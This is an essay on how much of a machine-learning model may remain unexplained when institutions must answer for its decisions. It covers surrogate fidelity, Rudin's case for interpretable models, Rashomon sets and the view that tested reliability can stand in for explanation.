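# How much of a machine-learning model may stay unexplained when people must answer for its decisions

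## What an explanation of a learned model leaves out, and what accountability asks for

A learned model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples, rather than a set of rules written by hand. Developers choose a general form, such as a neural network (layers of weighted sums, often with millions of adjustable numbers), and supply past cases with known outcomes. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers until the function's outputs come close to those outcomes. Banks, employers and public agencies use such models to decide, or help decide, who gets credit, a job, housing or welfare. Some of the models are so large that no one can say in ordinary terms how an application leads to an answer. Researchers have built many tools for explaining them, but these tools usually explain only part of what a model does. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about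 how much may stay unexplained when somebody has to answer for the decisions.

### Why a model can be opaque

Burrell (2016) distinguished three kinds of opacity in *How the machine thinks*, and many later writers start from that distinction. A model may be opaque because a company or a state keeps it secret, because the person looking at it lacks the technical training to read it, or because of the nature and scale of machine learning itself. In the third case, even an expert with full access cannot follow the model, because the mathematics of a large model does not correspond to steps of human reasoning.

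*Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman 2020) argues that secrecy and complexity are not new obstacles for the law, since a court can order a company to disclose a secret and can call an expert to interpret something complicated. Its main example of secrecy is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison, citing among other things a risk score from a proprietary program called COMPAS. The score was disclosed, but neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see or question how the program had produced it. An order to disclose the method might have helped him. Such an order would do much less in the case of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, whose own programmers could not explain the strategies with which it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Even full disclosure and expert help would not fully explain those strategies.

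*Residual opacity* is the part of a model's behaviour or workings that remains unexplained after people have given the best explanation available. Its size depends partly on choices. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for large language models, distinguishes the opacity that comes from training (how developers prepared the data and tuned the settings), which developers can often reduce, from the opacity of the model's internal representations, which it says they can only manage. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) concludes that an organisation controls how much technical opacity there is by choosing the algorithm. For example, a lender adds opacity if it picks a neural network when a short list of rules would have done nearly as well.

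### Copies of a model, and what they fail to match

One common way to explain an opaque model is to train a simpler model, called a *surrogate*, to imitate it, and then offer the surrogate as an explanation. *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes an early method, TREPAN. The program sends cases to a trained neural network, including artificial ones generated where more information would help, and records the network's outputs. It uses these to grow a decision tree, a flow chart of questions about the case. It first extends the tree where doing so could most improve agreement with the network, and it stops at a size limit (15 questions in the paper's tests) so that a person can still read the result.

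The basic method has hardly changed. With the explanation tool *ReasonX* (2026), a user fits the network, replaces the true labels in the data with the network's predictions, and trains a small decision tree on the relabeled data. Training one model on the outputs of another is called *distillation*.

How good is the copy? The usual measure is *fidelity*, the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same output as the model it explains. Write $f$ for the complex model, $g$ for the surrogate and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the cases. Then, in the form that *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) gives for models that sort cases into classes,

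$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\big(f(x_i) = g(x_i)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they do not. As far as outputs go, the residual opacity is whatever is left, $1 - F$.

Accuracy measures how often a model's answers match the truth, while fidelity measures how often a surrogate's answers match those of the model it explains, mistakes included. Craven and Shavlik reported both. On one of their four data sets, about DNA promoters, the tree gave the right answer for 87.6% of test cases but the network's answer for only 85.7%. The tree was therefore a fairly good classifier, but it was wrong about the network's answer in about one case in seven.

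In an invented example, a lender uses a neural network to approve or refuse 100,000 loan applications. Its staff train a small surrogate tree on the network's decisions. The tree agrees with the network on 96% of the applications, so $F = 0.96$, and 4,000 decisions have no explanation. That figure is a little high but plausible, since Craven and Shavlik's four trees reached between 85.7% and 95.9%. A tree small enough to read can match a network only so closely. The lender can list the 4,000 by running both models on every application, but the count alone doesn't show whether those applicants are scattered at random or mostly of one kind. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found gaps of up to 13.5% between groups in how well surrogates matched their models.

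Distillation is also used for *compression*, which means making a model smaller. Other forms of compression are pruning (removing parameters) and quantization (storing them less precisely). Engineers often get the best predictions by training several large models and averaging them, but then find the result too slow or too expensive to run for many users. So they train one smaller model on the outputs of the large ones and deploy that. This is easy to confuse with making a surrogate because the training step looks the same, but here the small model decides the cases, and it may well be another neural network that nobody can read.

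Suppose the lender's network were a compressed copy of a larger model and matched it on 96% of applications. That figure would measure how much of the larger model's behaviour survived compression, but it would explain none of the 100,000 decisions. The lender also couldn't simply reuse an explanation of the larger model, because the two models disagree on 4,000 applications and may reach the same answers in different ways on the rest. When a company reports that a distilled model agrees with the original 96% of the time, it therefore matters which of the two is making the decisions.

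### Outputs, workings and reasons

The lender's 4,000 cases are unexplained *outputs*, which are the easiest thing to count. The other 96,000 decisions may not be fully explained either. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) separates accounts of how a model functions internally from accounts of how it behaves, and a surrogate gives only the second kind. The tree can therefore reach the same decision as the network in a different way. For example, it might use income where the network uses some mixture of postcode and spending that happens to track income among this year's applicants.

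Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore compare surrogates with approximate models in science. Newtonian physics is good enough for most everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales, and people who know where it fails can use it safely. A surrogate is useful if its users know the same about it, and they complain that researchers in explainable AI generally avoid establishing where their approximations hold. So the model's *workings* can remain unexplained for all 100,000 decisions, including those the tree gets right.

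Knowing how a model works is different from having good reasons for its decisions. If the lender fully understood its network, it might find that the network marks down anyone who has moved house twice in a year. A refused applicant could still ask why a bank should treat people who move house as worse risks, or whether it is fair to do so. Someone at the bank would have to answer her, because inspecting the network would not. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) argues that the demand for explanation grows out of the human practice of justifying decisions, and that people ask for justification up to a point, not full transparency. This seems right. A human loan officer may give perfectly good reasons even though nobody can inspect his brain. It is also possible for a bank to use a three-line rule whose workings are fully visible and have no good reason for any of the lines.

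### Who asks for the account

Whether any of these gaps matters depends on what the lender must account for, and to whom. The most useful definition of accountability here comes from a study of European government by Bovens (2007), who proposed a narrow meaning because the word had become a vague term of praise. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship between an actor and a *forum*, the person or body to whom the actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

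An account in this sense usually has three stages: the actor informs the forum, the forum questions the actor about the adequacy of the information or the legitimacy of the conduct, and the forum judges. The consequences may be fines, penalties, a forced resignation or bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for instance, can often only expose and recommend, and leaves parliament to apply pressure. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He also considers transparency insufficient, because publishing something does not ensure that any particular forum will scrutinise it. If the lender put its surrogate tree on its website, it would be transparent up to a point, but it would not yet have accounted to anybody.

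The actor in this scheme is a person or an organisation. Here the lender answers for the decisions, and it must justify choosing the network, choosing the data, and going ahead knowing that 4,000 decisions had no explanation. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, apply the scheme to automated decisions and insist on this wider view. They argue that problems often begin outside the model, in the purpose an organisation uses it for or in the assumptions behind its design. They also describe unwitting opacity, which is not among Burrell's three kinds. It occurs when the people responsible never think to record the relevant facts about the process, perhaps because they do not realise that anyone will need them. Even a surrogate with $F = 1$ would leave out the lender's choices, the model's purpose, the design assumptions and the unrecorded facts.

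A public body typically answers to several forums at once, which want different information and apply different standards. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. A private lender has the same problem, and three of its forums matter most for unexplained decisions.

Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, hold that an explanation of a decision should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the outcome, and why two similar cases came out differently. The person affected, here a refused applicant, might ask any of these. That the tree matches the network on 96% of applications hardly matters to her, because hers may be among the 4,000 on which they disagree. If it is, the tree would approve her loan, and any reasons the lender read off it would be reasons for approval. She is also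 badly placed to judge whether the network is reliable in general, which takes statistical and computational expertise. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) assigns that task to developers and to the authorities that use the model.

A regulator or auditor examines whether patterns across many cases are lawful. When complaints arose that Apple's credit card gave men higher limits than women, regulators had to investigate a difference between groups. An auditor might do this without an explanation of each decision, provided that the 4,000 unexplained ones do not conceal the pattern in dispute. The auditor does need records that no surrogate contains: where the training data came from, what tests the lender ran, and who approved the system and on what grounds. However, Cobbe and colleagues warn that indiscriminate disclosure can hide the relevant facts as effectively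 as secrecy does.

Bovens observes that middle managers are both forum and actor. The data scientists account to the manager who decides whether to deploy the network, and that manager accounts to superiors and perhaps, in the end, to the regulator. Accountability in the narrow sense concerns what an actor has already done, but actors anticipate the judgement and adjust. The manager therefore has to guess, before deployment, what an applicant or an auditor will later ask, and whether the lender will have an answer.

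This position involves a conflict of interest. The manager influences how opaque the system is, and *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* points out that opacity may let decision-makers avoid accountability. A manager's comfort with 4,000 unexplained decisions is therefore weak evidence that anyone else should accept them.

The lender may not have to explain everything to everyone, because explanations take time and effort. Doshi-Velez and Kortz note that hospitals expect newly graduated doctors to explain their decisions to senior colleagues but do not expect this of experienced doctors, who make fewer errors and whose time is more valuable. Some limit is needed, and there are four main views on where to set it.

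One answer is that the lender must explain the whole model when the stakes are high, because it could use an *inherently interpretable model* (one whose workings people can read directly, such as a short rule list) and would often lose little by doing so. Another is that the lender may leave much of the model unexplained if it has tested the results thoroughly, which Chesterman compares to regulators approving medicines without knowing precisely how they work. Others would accept a partial explanation if it is *targeted*, meaning that the lender chose it to reveal a specified concern, such as a disparity between groups, rather than average behaviour. Still others hold that the limit depends on what the lender owes the applicant. In their view, if a decision calls for reasons and the lender has none to give, no percentage makes up for the lack and a machine should not be making the decision.

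## The view that high-stakes decisions need models with nothing left unexplained

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, sets the strictest limit. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that when a decision can seriously harm someone, people should stop trying to explain opaque models and use ones they can read. She calls a model a *black box* if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret.

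### From imperfect copies to a deployment rule

Rudin's first argument is about surrogates, the readable models used to explain black boxes. If a surrogate gave the same output as the black box on every input, people could decide cases with the surrogate and would no longer need the black box. Otherwise, the surrogate is wrong about the black box on some inputs. A surrogate with 90% fidelity is wrong about it in a tenth of cases. Rudin argues that someone who can't tell whether her case is in that tenth can't trust the surrogate, and so can't trust the black box either.

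Rudin also gives a real case in which a copy may have worked differently from the original. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a simple linear model to the scores of COMPAS, the program in the Loomis case. Race was a factor in this model, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks this does not follow. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a copy can use race to reproduce the scores of a program that does not use it.

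Cynthia Rudin thinks people accept black boxes mostly because they believe that complicated models predict better. She finds that this is often false for structured data (tables whose columns mean something, such as income or number of missed payments). When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Being able to interpret the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because the team could find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen.

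Black boxes also cause mistakes when people use them. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. The score also ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who could read the model would see the omission and could allow for it.

From these premises, Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should be made with inherently interpretable models. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Under this rule, a company that sold one anyway could be held accountable. She also offers a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

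*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) recommends interpretable models by default for many high-stakes decisions. It allows exceptions where a model is 100% accurate, where nobody needs a reason for the decision, or where there is no practical way to build an interpretable model. So on this view, nothing in a model should stay unexplained if an interpretable model would do equally well, but the view doesn't specify how much may stay unexplained in other cases.

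The lender with 100,000 applications can apply the rule fairly easily. Its tree and its network disagree on 4% of applications, so their accuracies can differ by at most 4 percentage points. They may be equally accurate, because the tree may be right in as many of the disputed cases as the network. In that case, Rudin would have the lender deploy the tree, which would leave no unexplained decisions to count. If the tree is half a point less accurate, it is less clear what "the same level of performance" requires. The reporting rule works better in that case, because the regulator gets both numbers and can question the lender's choice.

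### Why a good simple model is likely to exist

Rudin argues that a short list of rules can sometimes match a neural network because many data sets allow a large number of good models, some of which are simple. The statistician Leo Breiman named this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made the idea precise. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the collection of models under consideration, $\hat{L}(f)$ the average error of model $f$ on the training data, and $\hat{f}$ the model with the lowest error. For a tolerance $\theta$, the *Rashomon set* is

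$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}.$$

If the best model errs on 27% of cases and $\theta$ is 0.01, the set contains every model that errs on at most 28%. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of $\mathcal{F}$ that falls in the set.

The simplest of their results treats the simple models as a random sample from $\mathcal{F}$. If a share $r$ of all models is good, a sample of $k$ models contains at least one good one with probability of about

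$$1 - (1 - r)^k.$$

If 1% of 100,000 models are good, a random sample of 526 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one good model. Semenova and colleagues call the example artificial because nobody chooses simple models at random.

A more realistic result assumes that every good model has a simple model within a distance $\delta$ of it, and that models close to each other have similar errors. If we pack the Rashomon set with as many non-overlapping balls of radius $\delta$ as will fit, each ball contains at least one simple model, so the set contains at least as many simple, accurate models as there are balls. A larger set has room for more balls. Both assumptions are necessary. If the simple models were all in one part of $\mathcal{F}$, a large Rashomon set elsewhere could contain none of them.

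Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify for the methods and data used in practice. As an easier check, they suggest running several kinds of algorithm. If all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large. They tested this on 38 tabular data sets by sampling decision trees. Where the Rashomon ratio was largest, five kinds of algorithm, from logistic regression to boosted trees, performed within about 5% of one another.

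That supports the theory only loosely. Five percentage points would mean 5,000 more wrong decisions for the lender. The "large" ratios in the experiment were also around $10^{-37}$%, far below the 1% in the random-sample example, so for real data the theory depends almost entirely on simple models being well spread among the good ones.

Further work links large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning that identical inputs can lead to different outcomes. For example, two borrowers may have the same records, but one of them loses her job. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), by Rudin and colleagues, sets out why simpler models often suit such data. Random outcomes make a model's performance on past cases a poorer guide to its performance on new ones, because a complex model fits the accidents as well as the pattern. A developer who checks the model on held-out data notices this and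 switches to a simpler class. A larger fraction of the models in that class perform about equally well, which, by the packing argument, suggests that even simpler models would do.

A surrogate learns from the outputs of a trained network, which contain no noise because the network gives the same output every time it sees the same application. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between simplicity and fidelity when people imitate a model they have already chosen, but usually not when they predict noisy outcomes directly. The lender's 96% measures only how well the surrogate copies the network. To find out whether it needs the network, the lender would need to train a tree on its repayment records.

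### What readable models cost in accuracy

The best-known test uses loan data that FICO, an American credit-scoring company, released for a competition in 2018. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then to explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead and won a prize. Rudin and colleagues later compared several methods over ten test splits of the same 23-feature data.

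| Model | Readable? | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | Yes | 73.8% ± 2.0 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 73.1% ± 2.3 |
| Boosted trees | No | 72.3% ± 2.4 |
| Eight-layer neural network | No | 72.2% ± 2.2 |
| Random forest | No | 69.7% ± 1.7 |

An additive model scores each feature separately and adds the scores. The two-layer version does this within groups of related features and then combines the groups. A decision tree with only seven end points reached about 72% accuracy. The differences among the top four models are too small to rank them. Every model misclassifies more than a quarter of these borrowers, so the data are certainly noisy, and they also seem to come from an unusually difficult group of high-risk applicants.

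In a 2001 comment on Breiman's work, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at the company now called FICO, reported that all his models with 27 to 36 features performed the same. He also reported that his scorecard slightly beat a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman called this case an exception, but Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that it is the norm.

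In criminal justice, Rudin compares COMPAS with three rules that a learning program called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and they predict no arrest for everyone else. The rules and COMPAS have similar rates of false positives and false negatives. This is good evidence against paying for a secret program, but weaker evidence that complex models are unnecessary, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin believes it would be readable if its owner disclosed it.

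Much of this evidence comes from Rudin and her co-authors, so contrary results deserve attention. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), the experimenters trained models from many families on two tabular data sets and kept every model whose squared error was within 15% of the best. No model from a readable family qualified on either data set. The 16 that qualified for California house prices were all boosted ensembles, which add up many small trees, and the 27 that qualified for wine quality were all ensembles too. In one study of lending, a simple model also did worse.

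The theory concerns which models exist, not which ones a particular set of training programs finds, so these results do not refute it. But a lender can only deploy a model it has found. Some researchers assume that interpretability reduces accuracy, including Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, whose trees pass difficult cases to a black box. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) also studies models that are readable for only some cases, and their accuracy typically falls as the readable part handles more cases.

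In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell and colleagues (2022) tested whether accuracy trades off against explainability in public policy tasks in education and housing. They measured models' accuracy and how well people understood them, for example by asking people to predict a model's output or name its most important feature. They found no direct trade-off, which supports Rudin's view. But they also found that people understood black boxes with explanations about as well as supposedly interpretable models, and that extra information about a model sometimes confused them. These findings don't support her view, because an applicant may still not understand a model that is readable in principle.

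### Images and text

Rudin acknowledges that the claim is much weaker for images and text. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so there is little noise to produce a large Rashomon set. In her 2025 essay, she grants that very complex neural networks dominate both fields and limits her argument against a trade-off to noisy problems, which are mostly tabular.

Rudin thinks image networks can be made partly readable. One design, by Chen, Li and colleagues, gives a neural network an extra layer that stores typical parts of training images, such as the head of a blue jay. Given a new photograph, the network finds the parts that resemble the stored ones and classifies the bird by a weighted sum of the similarity scores. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the originals, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) treats such results as evidence that image problems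 have Rashomon sets too.

These networks still leave much unexplained. A user can see that the network matched a head in one photograph to a head in another, but the measure of resemblance is learned, and the layers beneath it are ordinary neural network layers. Rudin can call the design interpretable because she defines the word separately for each field and treats it as a matter of degree. The standard is lower for photographs than for loans, where "interpretable" can mean that an applicant could work out her own result with a pencil.

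*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to build readability into language models during training. Its starting point is that many different networks can do equally well on the training task, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of a finished network describes one arbitrary member of a large set. Building in readability during training restricts which of these networks can result. No one has yet shown for language, as Rudin's group has for loans, that a model a person can read in full performs as well as the best opaque one.

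### The asthma rule

The most famous example in favour of readable models supports them even if they are less accurate. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, by a wide margin over logistic regression. Another model was a set of readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

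The rule was true of the data. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have taken away the care that had kept their death rate low. The team suspected that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody had noticed. They decided the networks were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

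Ordinary accuracy tests would probably not have caught this, because patients in the test data had received the same intensive care. A person who knew some medicine caught it by reading the rule. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more flexible additive model to pneumonia data and found the asthma pattern again, this time as a term that an expert could see and remove. The model was about as accurate as the best black boxes.

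The case does not quite establish Rudin's rule. The readable rules revealed a problem in the data, and a hospital could train such a model as a check while still using something else to decide. Rudin gives a similar example of a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine and not the state of the patient's lungs. She says that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the problem. If so, a partial explanation can sometimes reveal a dangerous error. But a hospital cannot know in advance that the explanation it has chosen will cover the part of the model where the error lies.

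### Objections, and how far the replies go

The opening dilemma holds for surrogates, but some other explanations can be correct without making the model unnecessary. Suppose the lender tells an applicant that the network would have approved her loan if she had owed $1,000 less. The lender can check that this is exactly true by running the network again with the lower debt, but nobody could use the statement to decide other applications.

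Rudin argues that such counterfactual explanations are not enough. Several changes might each lead to approval, and the useful one is the one the applicant could make most easily, but the lender rarely knows which that is. A counterfactual also doesn't help anyone combine the score with facts outside the database. Both points seem right to me, but they show that the explanation is incomplete, not that it is wrong.

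Rudin overstates the problem in one respect, because the lender can list the 4,000 outputs that the tree gets wrong. Some of these errors may also be irrelevant to a given question. For example, an auditor comparing men and women can still use the tree if its errors don't change the comparison.

The first reply is Rudin's complaint about ProPublica, which applies to the 96,000 outputs that match. The second is that somebody has to establish that the errors are harmless, which means investigating both the black box and its explanation. Rudin notes that the user then has two models to troubleshoot instead of one. The second reply is strong when a readable model would do as well, because the extra work brings no benefit, but that work may be justified when a readable model would do clearly worse.

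A readable model can also leave its choice of variables unjustified. The Florida rules predict an arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a woman of the same age and record. Though anyone can see how the rules produce this difference, it still needs defending. Rudin accepts that a readable model need not be causal. Past crimes may predict future ones without causing them, and in her view that is good enough for prediction. But people cannot tell from reading the model whether it is good enough for detaining someone.

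The Rashomon effect makes this worse, because equally accurate models can rely on different variables. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled the FICO data on applicants' revolving debt as a share of their credit limits, the error of logistic regression rose by 23%, while the two-layer additive model's error did not change. An applicant refused mainly because of this debt could reasonably ask why the lender hadn't used the other model.

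Rudin and colleagues see an advantage in having many readable models that do equally well. The lender can search among them for one that treats groups more equally or agrees with what experts know, and a critic can check a claim that no fairer model exists. Rudin's comparison of COMPAS with CORELS lists sex as an optional factor, so a court could demand a version without it. This is a good reply, but the people who choose the model must then justify their choice with reasons that don't come from the data.

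The rule also has a practical weakness. It depends on whether an interpretable model exists, and the party best placed to look for one may prefer not to find it. Rudin and colleagues report that CART, a tree-growing method from 1984 that is still widely taught, rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, the set of models nearly as accurate as the best one. A lender that tried only CART could truthfully report a gap in accuracy and keep using its neural network. Rudin acknowledges that building a good interpretable model also takes expertise and hard computation, but she thinks avoiding a flawed model is worth that effort when the stakes are high.

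Recent software makes a poor search for a readable model harder to excuse, at least for small trees. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) approximates the whole set of good sparse trees with orders of magnitude less time and memory than earlier methods, and usually recovers almost all of it. *Falling Trees* (2026) adds a readable class of models for ranking cases by risk. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) points out that nobody can yet compute the set of good models efficiently for most other kinds of model. A regulator who adopted Rudin's rule would therefore have to specify which readable methods a lender must try before claiming that none works.

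## The view that tested performance can stand in for explanation

The lender may search thoroughly and still find no readable model that predicts as well as its network. Rudin's rule does not cover that case. Other writers would let the lender use the network if good tests showed that it worked. They see explanation as one way, and often not the best way, to find out whether people can rely on a model.

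### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. With both drugs, they relied on evidence that patients got better. Cases like these support Chesterman's comparison of opaque models with medicines.

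Defenders of testing add that plausible explanations have done harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped one trial of beta-carotene and retinol early because the people taking them had higher rates of lung cancer and death than the control group. When knowledge of causes is this patchy, a careful test is better evidence than an account of the mechanism. A hospital that chooses a readable model over a more accurate opaque one will miss some diseases and send other patients for tests they don't need.

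The proposal calls for strict testing. Regulators would approve a model for particular tasks, as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test the model on data from several settings and look for circumstances in which it becomes inaccurate. They would then compare it with existing practice in a trial that measures outcomes people care about, and keep auditing it after release. The lender, for example, might run the network alongside its loan officers and compare how many borrowers repay.

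Defenders of testing also read the asthma case differently. The pneumonia models correctly predicted who would die given the usual care, which included intensive care for patients with asthma. But the hospital wanted to know who could safely go without that care, and nobody had tested the models on that question. Their remedy would be to forbid any use for which developers haven't validated the model.

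This diagnoses the mistake well, but testing may not have been a good way to discover it. A trial that sent patients home based on the model's predictions would have revealed the problem through the deaths of people with asthma, whereas reading the rule put nobody at risk. Even if the final decision rests on testing, reading a model can help people decide which tests to run and which would be too dangerous.

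### Reliability as a reason to believe

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a philosophical basis for relying on tests. They first criticize explanation tools. Suppose a doctor uses an opaque program to classify skin cancers, and a second program draws a decision tree to show how the first one uses the size, shape and colour of a mole. She needs a reason to believe that the tree describes the first program correctly. If the second program is opaque too, she has the same problem with it as with the first.

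This problem is smaller than Durán and Jongsma think, at least for outputs, because the lender can measure how closely its surrogate's outputs match the model's. Their argument also doesn't apply to inherently interpretable models, because users of those models don't need a second program. Their main objection to such models is that insisting on them might defeat the purpose of using AI. That objection is weak for credit data, where interpretable models often predict about as well as opaque ones.

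Their own account, *computational reliabilism*, holds that people are justified in believing a system's result if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff who can't follow the calculation may still trust the dose if they have good evidence that the program is reliable.

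In earlier work on computer simulations, Durán and Formanek proposed four kinds of evidence. Developers can compare the program's answers with known solutions and experimental data. They can also check whether a result depends on some artificial feature of the model, such as a poor simplification. The other two kinds are the record of earlier successes and failures and the judgement of experts. Durán and Jongsma give expert judgement the most weight in medicine, where they expect doctors to remain at the centre of decisions.

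In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) answered critics that the list is open to additions, that they had not ranked its items, and that trust comes in degrees. They would add measures of a model's uncertainty, for example. This makes the account flexible, but it doesn't tell the lender when it has enough evidence. They are also inconsistent about transparency. They present reliabilism as an alternative that doesn't require it, yet they call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

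Even good evidence that a model is reliable doesn't settle how to act on its output. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups can believe the warning and say that they are putting safety first. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) start from this difference between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it. They find some of the case for reliabilism compelling but still see reasons for fear.

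The gap matters for accountability because a forum judges conduct. Durán and Jongsma think doctors can answer for their use of an opaque system, just as they answer for using MRI scanners whose workings they don't fully understand. But a doctor must be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good, and must notice if her own skills are declining. The lender's manager would have similar duties. He could meet them without explaining every refusal, but he would have to know much about the network's data, tests and usual failures.

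### Opacity as a choice

Most people who ask for a readable model want it for some further purpose, such as finding errors, checking for discrimination or deciding whether to trust the results. If the lender can do these things in other ways, there is much less reason to demand that everyone be able to follow the network.

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, goes further and denies that any system is wholly inscrutable. Somebody built the system for a purpose and decided it was good enough to use, so we can ask that person why. Kroll distinguishes two ways of understanding a system without following each calculation. One is to examine its design, by finding out what its makers required of it, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. The other is to examine its behaviour, by measuring its inputs, outputs and effects in the world.

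Aircraft design shows how the two fit together. Engineers start with a property that must always hold, such as that moving a control always moves the right surface on the plane. They may then require several actuators for each surface in case one fails. In safety-critical fields, developers also write an *assurance case*, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system does what they intend. The lender could similarly require that a higher income, with everything else equal, never turn an approval into a refusal, and then give an auditor evidence that the network meets this requirement.

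Kroll concedes that some systems are hard to understand, often because developers applied a learning program to data without deciding what the result should capture. He thinks an organisation commits malpractice if it uses such a system for an unsuitable purpose, and that calling the harm unforeseeable excuses it in advance. He also thinks it is malpractice not to make decisions reproducible where reproducibility matters, because engineers can always build it in. On this view, the lender can't use the network's complexity as an excuse when a regulator asks about its decisions.

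However, Kroll asks for more than accuracy. He imagines a credit model that has learned that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay. He would reject it even if the correlation were strong, because wearing good clothes doesn't make anyone creditworthy and applicants could buy a suit to fool the model. Under the medicine analogy, associations that nobody can explain are acceptable as long as the predictions hold up in tests. The two positions have different consequences for a network with hundreds of inputs. A lender applying Kroll's standard would have to know whether the network relied on some combination of inputs that, like clothes, predicts repayment without making anyone creditworthy. For that, it might need a partial explanation after all.

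### Are human deciders any better?

Defenders of tested models often compare them with human decision-makers. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making is opaque too. They worry that people overestimate how transparent humans can be, and so hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Doshi-Velez and Kortz likewise note that people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterwards. For now, they recommend holding AI systems to a standard of explanation similar to the current one for humans.

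In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out the argument in two premises to reject it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to think opaque AI should be more transparent.

The second premise looks doubtful even if the first is true. Perhaps human decisions are also too opaque, and people put up with this because they can't do much about it. A bank can't redesign a loan officer's brain, but it can choose a different model. Unlike a network, a loan officer also has a right to privacy that protects against intrusive inspection.

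Other replies defend a higher standard for machines in particular situations. If an artefact malfunctions because of some technical detail, nobody can understand what went wrong without an explanation at the level of its design, whereas goals and reasons are often enough to explain what a person did. Flaws in a machine can also affect more people. A network with an odd prejudice applies it to all 100,000 applicants, while an officer with the same prejudice may affect a few hundred, and her colleagues may not share it.

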